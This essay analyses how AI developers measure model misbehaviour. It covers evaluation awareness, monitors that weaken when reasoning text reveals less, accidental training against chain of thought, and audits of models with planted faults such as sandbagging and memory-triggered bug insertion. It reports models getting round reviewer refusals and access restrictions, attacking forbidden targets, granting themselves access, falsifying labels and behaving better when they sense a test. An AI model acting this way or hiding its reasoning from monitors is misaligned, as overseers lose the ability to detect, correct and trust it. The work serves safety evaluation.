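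In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train covert behaviour out of OpenAI's o3 model. Covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from about 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But references to being tested also became more common in the model's reasoning. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers altered how much the reasoning treated the situation as a test and compared what the model did next. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common when it did not. The researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the fall.

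Test recognition would have had to be very common to explain the whole fall. Suppose the trained model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, but still does so at least 13% of the time when it does not. It would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests (1 − 0.4/13) to bring the overall rate down to 0.4%. A smaller increase in recognition could still have made a real improvement look larger than it was.

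Counting how often a model mentions a test may not be enough to correct for this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six models wrote with their internal activity. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference in activity gave them a direction for scoring how test-like other prompts were. In each model's best layer, a random test question scored as more test-like than a random real conversation over 70% of the time.

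Yet a judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in 94% to nearly 100% of the answers. The correlation between the internal score and the judge's score never exceeded 0.19 in any model or layer, and was usually no higher than for a randomly chosen direction. If the internal score does measure recognition, excluding the answers that mention a test would leave many in which the model recognised the test without saying so. However, the score may partly reflect style, because test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in other ways.

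Developers can also change this internal activity while a model is running. Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview and repeated its behavioural tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse. The effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation was limited. The ordinary tests therefore probably made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was in some respects.

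The method may cause some of the extra misbehaviour by disrupting the model generally, since Heidari and colleagues found that strong changes to a model's internal activity could make it return empty answers. Making equally strong changes in random directions would help show how much misbehaviour comes from disruption alone. Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal misbehaviour that appears only when a model believes a situation is real, and it did not use the method in its most realistic tests.

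For this reason, Anthropic relies mainly on records of employees' real use of the model, where the model has no test to recognise. These records contain fewer extreme situations than a deliberate test, and finding misbehaviour in them still depends on the monitors.

### GPT-6 Astra and less revealing reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both a large fall in flags and a loss of detection. To compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company took 54,218 tasks that employees had given its coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had both models produce that turn, and used another model to simulate any tool responses. A monitor then rated the results, raising 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%.

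Both models did the same tasks, so a change in exposure cannot explain the fall. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the difference is nearly four times its standard error. But the monitor judged behaviour from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. The real fall would be about 42% if the monitor was 80% as sensitive to Astra's misbehaviour as to Sol's, and zero if it was 47% as sensitive. The monitor flagged searches for passwords and other credentials more often in Astra than in Sol, so a uniform loss of sensitivity can't be the whole explanation.

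Tests based on what the models did, rather than what they wrote in their reasoning, also favour a real improvement:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round warnings or access restrictions | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden target planted near a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |

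The first three rows are for the highest reasoning setting, and the last is for models without the usual instructions on when to ask for approval. OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them.

Evaluation awareness is harder to rule out. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of it 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore compared the models on only the tasks where neither showed such signs. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly stated awareness doesn't explain the fall, although unstated awareness might.

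OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was by having a model choose between real records and Astra's simulated ones. The model picked the simulated record as the real one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would have given about 50%.

Apollo Research tested Astra for three days. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

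A new test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found misbehaviour that OpenAI's test with planted targets had not. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software suppliers or otherwise went beyond its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. Such awareness can make a model look worse as well as better, so the 12% could overstate what Astra would do in reality.

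OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training, but other changes may have made the reasoning less revealing. Astra can complete more tasks without writing any reasoning, and its ability to control what it writes grew during reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI had previously found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning text and got worse at it with further training.

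Even training a model to write less can weaken detection. When Anwar and colleagues trained another model to use shorter reasoning, a judge's average score for the reasoning's completeness and clarity fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on difficult science questions. The full repair recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Developers therefore need to remeasure a monitor's sensitivity for each new model, even if they never train against the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also calls for ways of auditing models that do not depend on their reasoning text.

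### Keeping a detector out of training

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts: one to train a model, one to choose between versions, and one for a final test. Anthropic applies this division to misbehaviour. When its monitors or audits find a problem, staff create a simple test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a remedy. The training data comes from a different source. The monitors and audits serve as the final test, so staff do not train against them or use them to tune the remedy.

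Early users of Mythos Preview at Anthropic found that it sometimes gave itself extra access or deleted things to get past an obstacle. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour, but made them unlike both its tests and the situations in which the problem had appeared. It gave no reward for completing these tasks, because a reward might have encouraged the model to misbehave less visibly.

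Findings from the outer layer still influence which remedies developers try, and frequent use of the same detector can make it less reliable even without direct training against it. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model with the same fault rate, and the detector flags an average of 100 cases in each, with chance variation of about 10. The lowest of the ten counts will be about 85 on average, so choosing that version will look like a 15% improvement. Running the same detector on new records would expose this error. But if the chosen version has fewer flags because its faults are harder to see, new records won't reveal the problem, and the developer needs a different kind of detector.

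The outer layer also needs to be independent of the models it checks. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor and grade other Claude models, so the models may share blind spots or, in principle, cooperate to hide misbehaviour. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of these at random or by other methods that did not use a model's scores. They found few important misses and no signs of deliberate tampering.

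A related rule is to keep reasoning text away from the code and models that assign rewards in training. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had broken this rule in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected some tasks involving computer use, office work and science, and had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much it changed the models' reasoning. Comparing flags between these models would not show the size of the effect, because the error affected all of them.

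Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, means reasoning text) points out that this was at least the second independent error of its kind. It suggests that someone should have checked 100 random examples of the reward code's input. If 8% of episodes were affected, this check would have had only about a one in 4,000 chance of missing the error (0.92¹⁰⁰). An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. A more sensitive test is to change only the reasoning in many stored episodes and see whether the reward changes.

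In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found various problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those environments only after fixing them. Later in the year, it introduced a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from high-risk training environments, and made changes intended to avoid rewarding models for evading the monitor.

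OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally shown models' reasoning to some of its graders, including one used in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no measurable effect on the graders' scores or on a general measure of how well monitors could read the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes this as moderately strong evidence, but not proof, that the error did little damage.

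The review describes how a rare but important sign could still have disappeared. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, or 15 of every million episodes overall, and the grader penalised it each time. (The review gives a figure ten times too high because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning this desire without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the general measure would not change. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind. To test for this, a developer would have to measure such statements separately, just as an inspector's recall has to be measured separately for hard faults.

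Redwood Research notes that even when graders don't see a model's reasoning, rewarding or penalising its final answers can change that reasoning. It also notes that training a new model on an older one's reasoning may pass on the older model's habits. Both could matter more than the small share of episodes affected by accident.

### Planting misaligned models

To test an audit of a whole model, researchers can train a model to have a hidden fault and see whether auditors find it. This is like planting a faulty part in a factory, except that the auditors have to work out how the model behaves in situations they may not have thought of.

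By April 2026, Anthropic counted four such exercises, though it described five sets of models:

| Planted models | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to be subtly misaligned and to make this hard to discover | People | Found the misalignment and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, instructed to show various odd behaviours | Automated system | Found 7 of 10 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, made with realistic changes to normal training | Automated system, then a brief review by people | Rated all four worse than ordinary versions |
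| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic but not to hide it | A person and an automated agent | Found all three and wrongly flagged neither of two harmless models |
| Latest exercise: a model that inserts bugs only after several sessions with the same memory file | Anthropic's audit | Missed |

These results only roughly measure the audits' sensitivity. The exact 95% interval is 35% to 93% for 7 of 10 and 29% to 100% for 3 of 3. Clearing two harmless models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%. The exercises also differed in difficulty. Anthropic extensively optimised only the Haiku model to make its misalignment hard to find, and the three Sonnet 4.5 models had no training in concealment. Combining the results into one percentage would therefore not show how likely an audit is to find a fault in a real model.

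Knowing which types of fault auditors miss can be more useful than knowing the total. One of the three faults that the automated system missed was *sandbagging* on research tasks, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. Sandbagging is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability, and Anthropic considers it relevant to the most serious risks from its models.

The latest miss shows that a clean audit does not rule out misbehaviour that needs unusual conditions. If every test started with an empty memory file, this model would never have a chance to insert bugs, so better judgement by the auditors would not help. The audit would have to include several linked sessions to find the fault.

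The monitors used in deployment caught the planted model's harmful behaviour, and the training monitors flagged the data used to create it, so the experiment doesn't show that all of Anthropic's safeguards would have failed. It also doesn't show that Mythos Preview has a hidden fault of this kind. Anthropic says its employees' current use would not trigger the behaviour, though a new tool could change that.

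The latest model had a different fault from the earlier ones, so the audits may have missed it because it was harder to find, rather than because the audits had become less sensitive. Anthropic could check this by running its earlier audit methods on the latest model and its current methods on the earlier models.

As in financial auditing, the value of a clean result depends on the audit's sensitivity. Suppose there is a 10% chance before the audit that a new model has a certain kind of hidden fault, and the audit never flags a sound model. If the audit finds 70% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance to 3.2%:

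0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) = 0.032

The interval for the automated auditor's sensitivity runs from 35% to 93%. After a clean result, the chance that the fault is present would be 6.7% at the low end and 0.8% at the high end. If the audit cannot trigger the fault at all, the chance stays at 10%.

Tracking whether audits are getting better or worse would take many more models with planted faults. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.6 takes about 80 planted faults in each period, which here would mean 80 separate models. A developer can reduce that number by running every new version of its audit on the same collection of models, as long as it regularly adds new ones and mixes in ordinary models without telling the auditors which are which.
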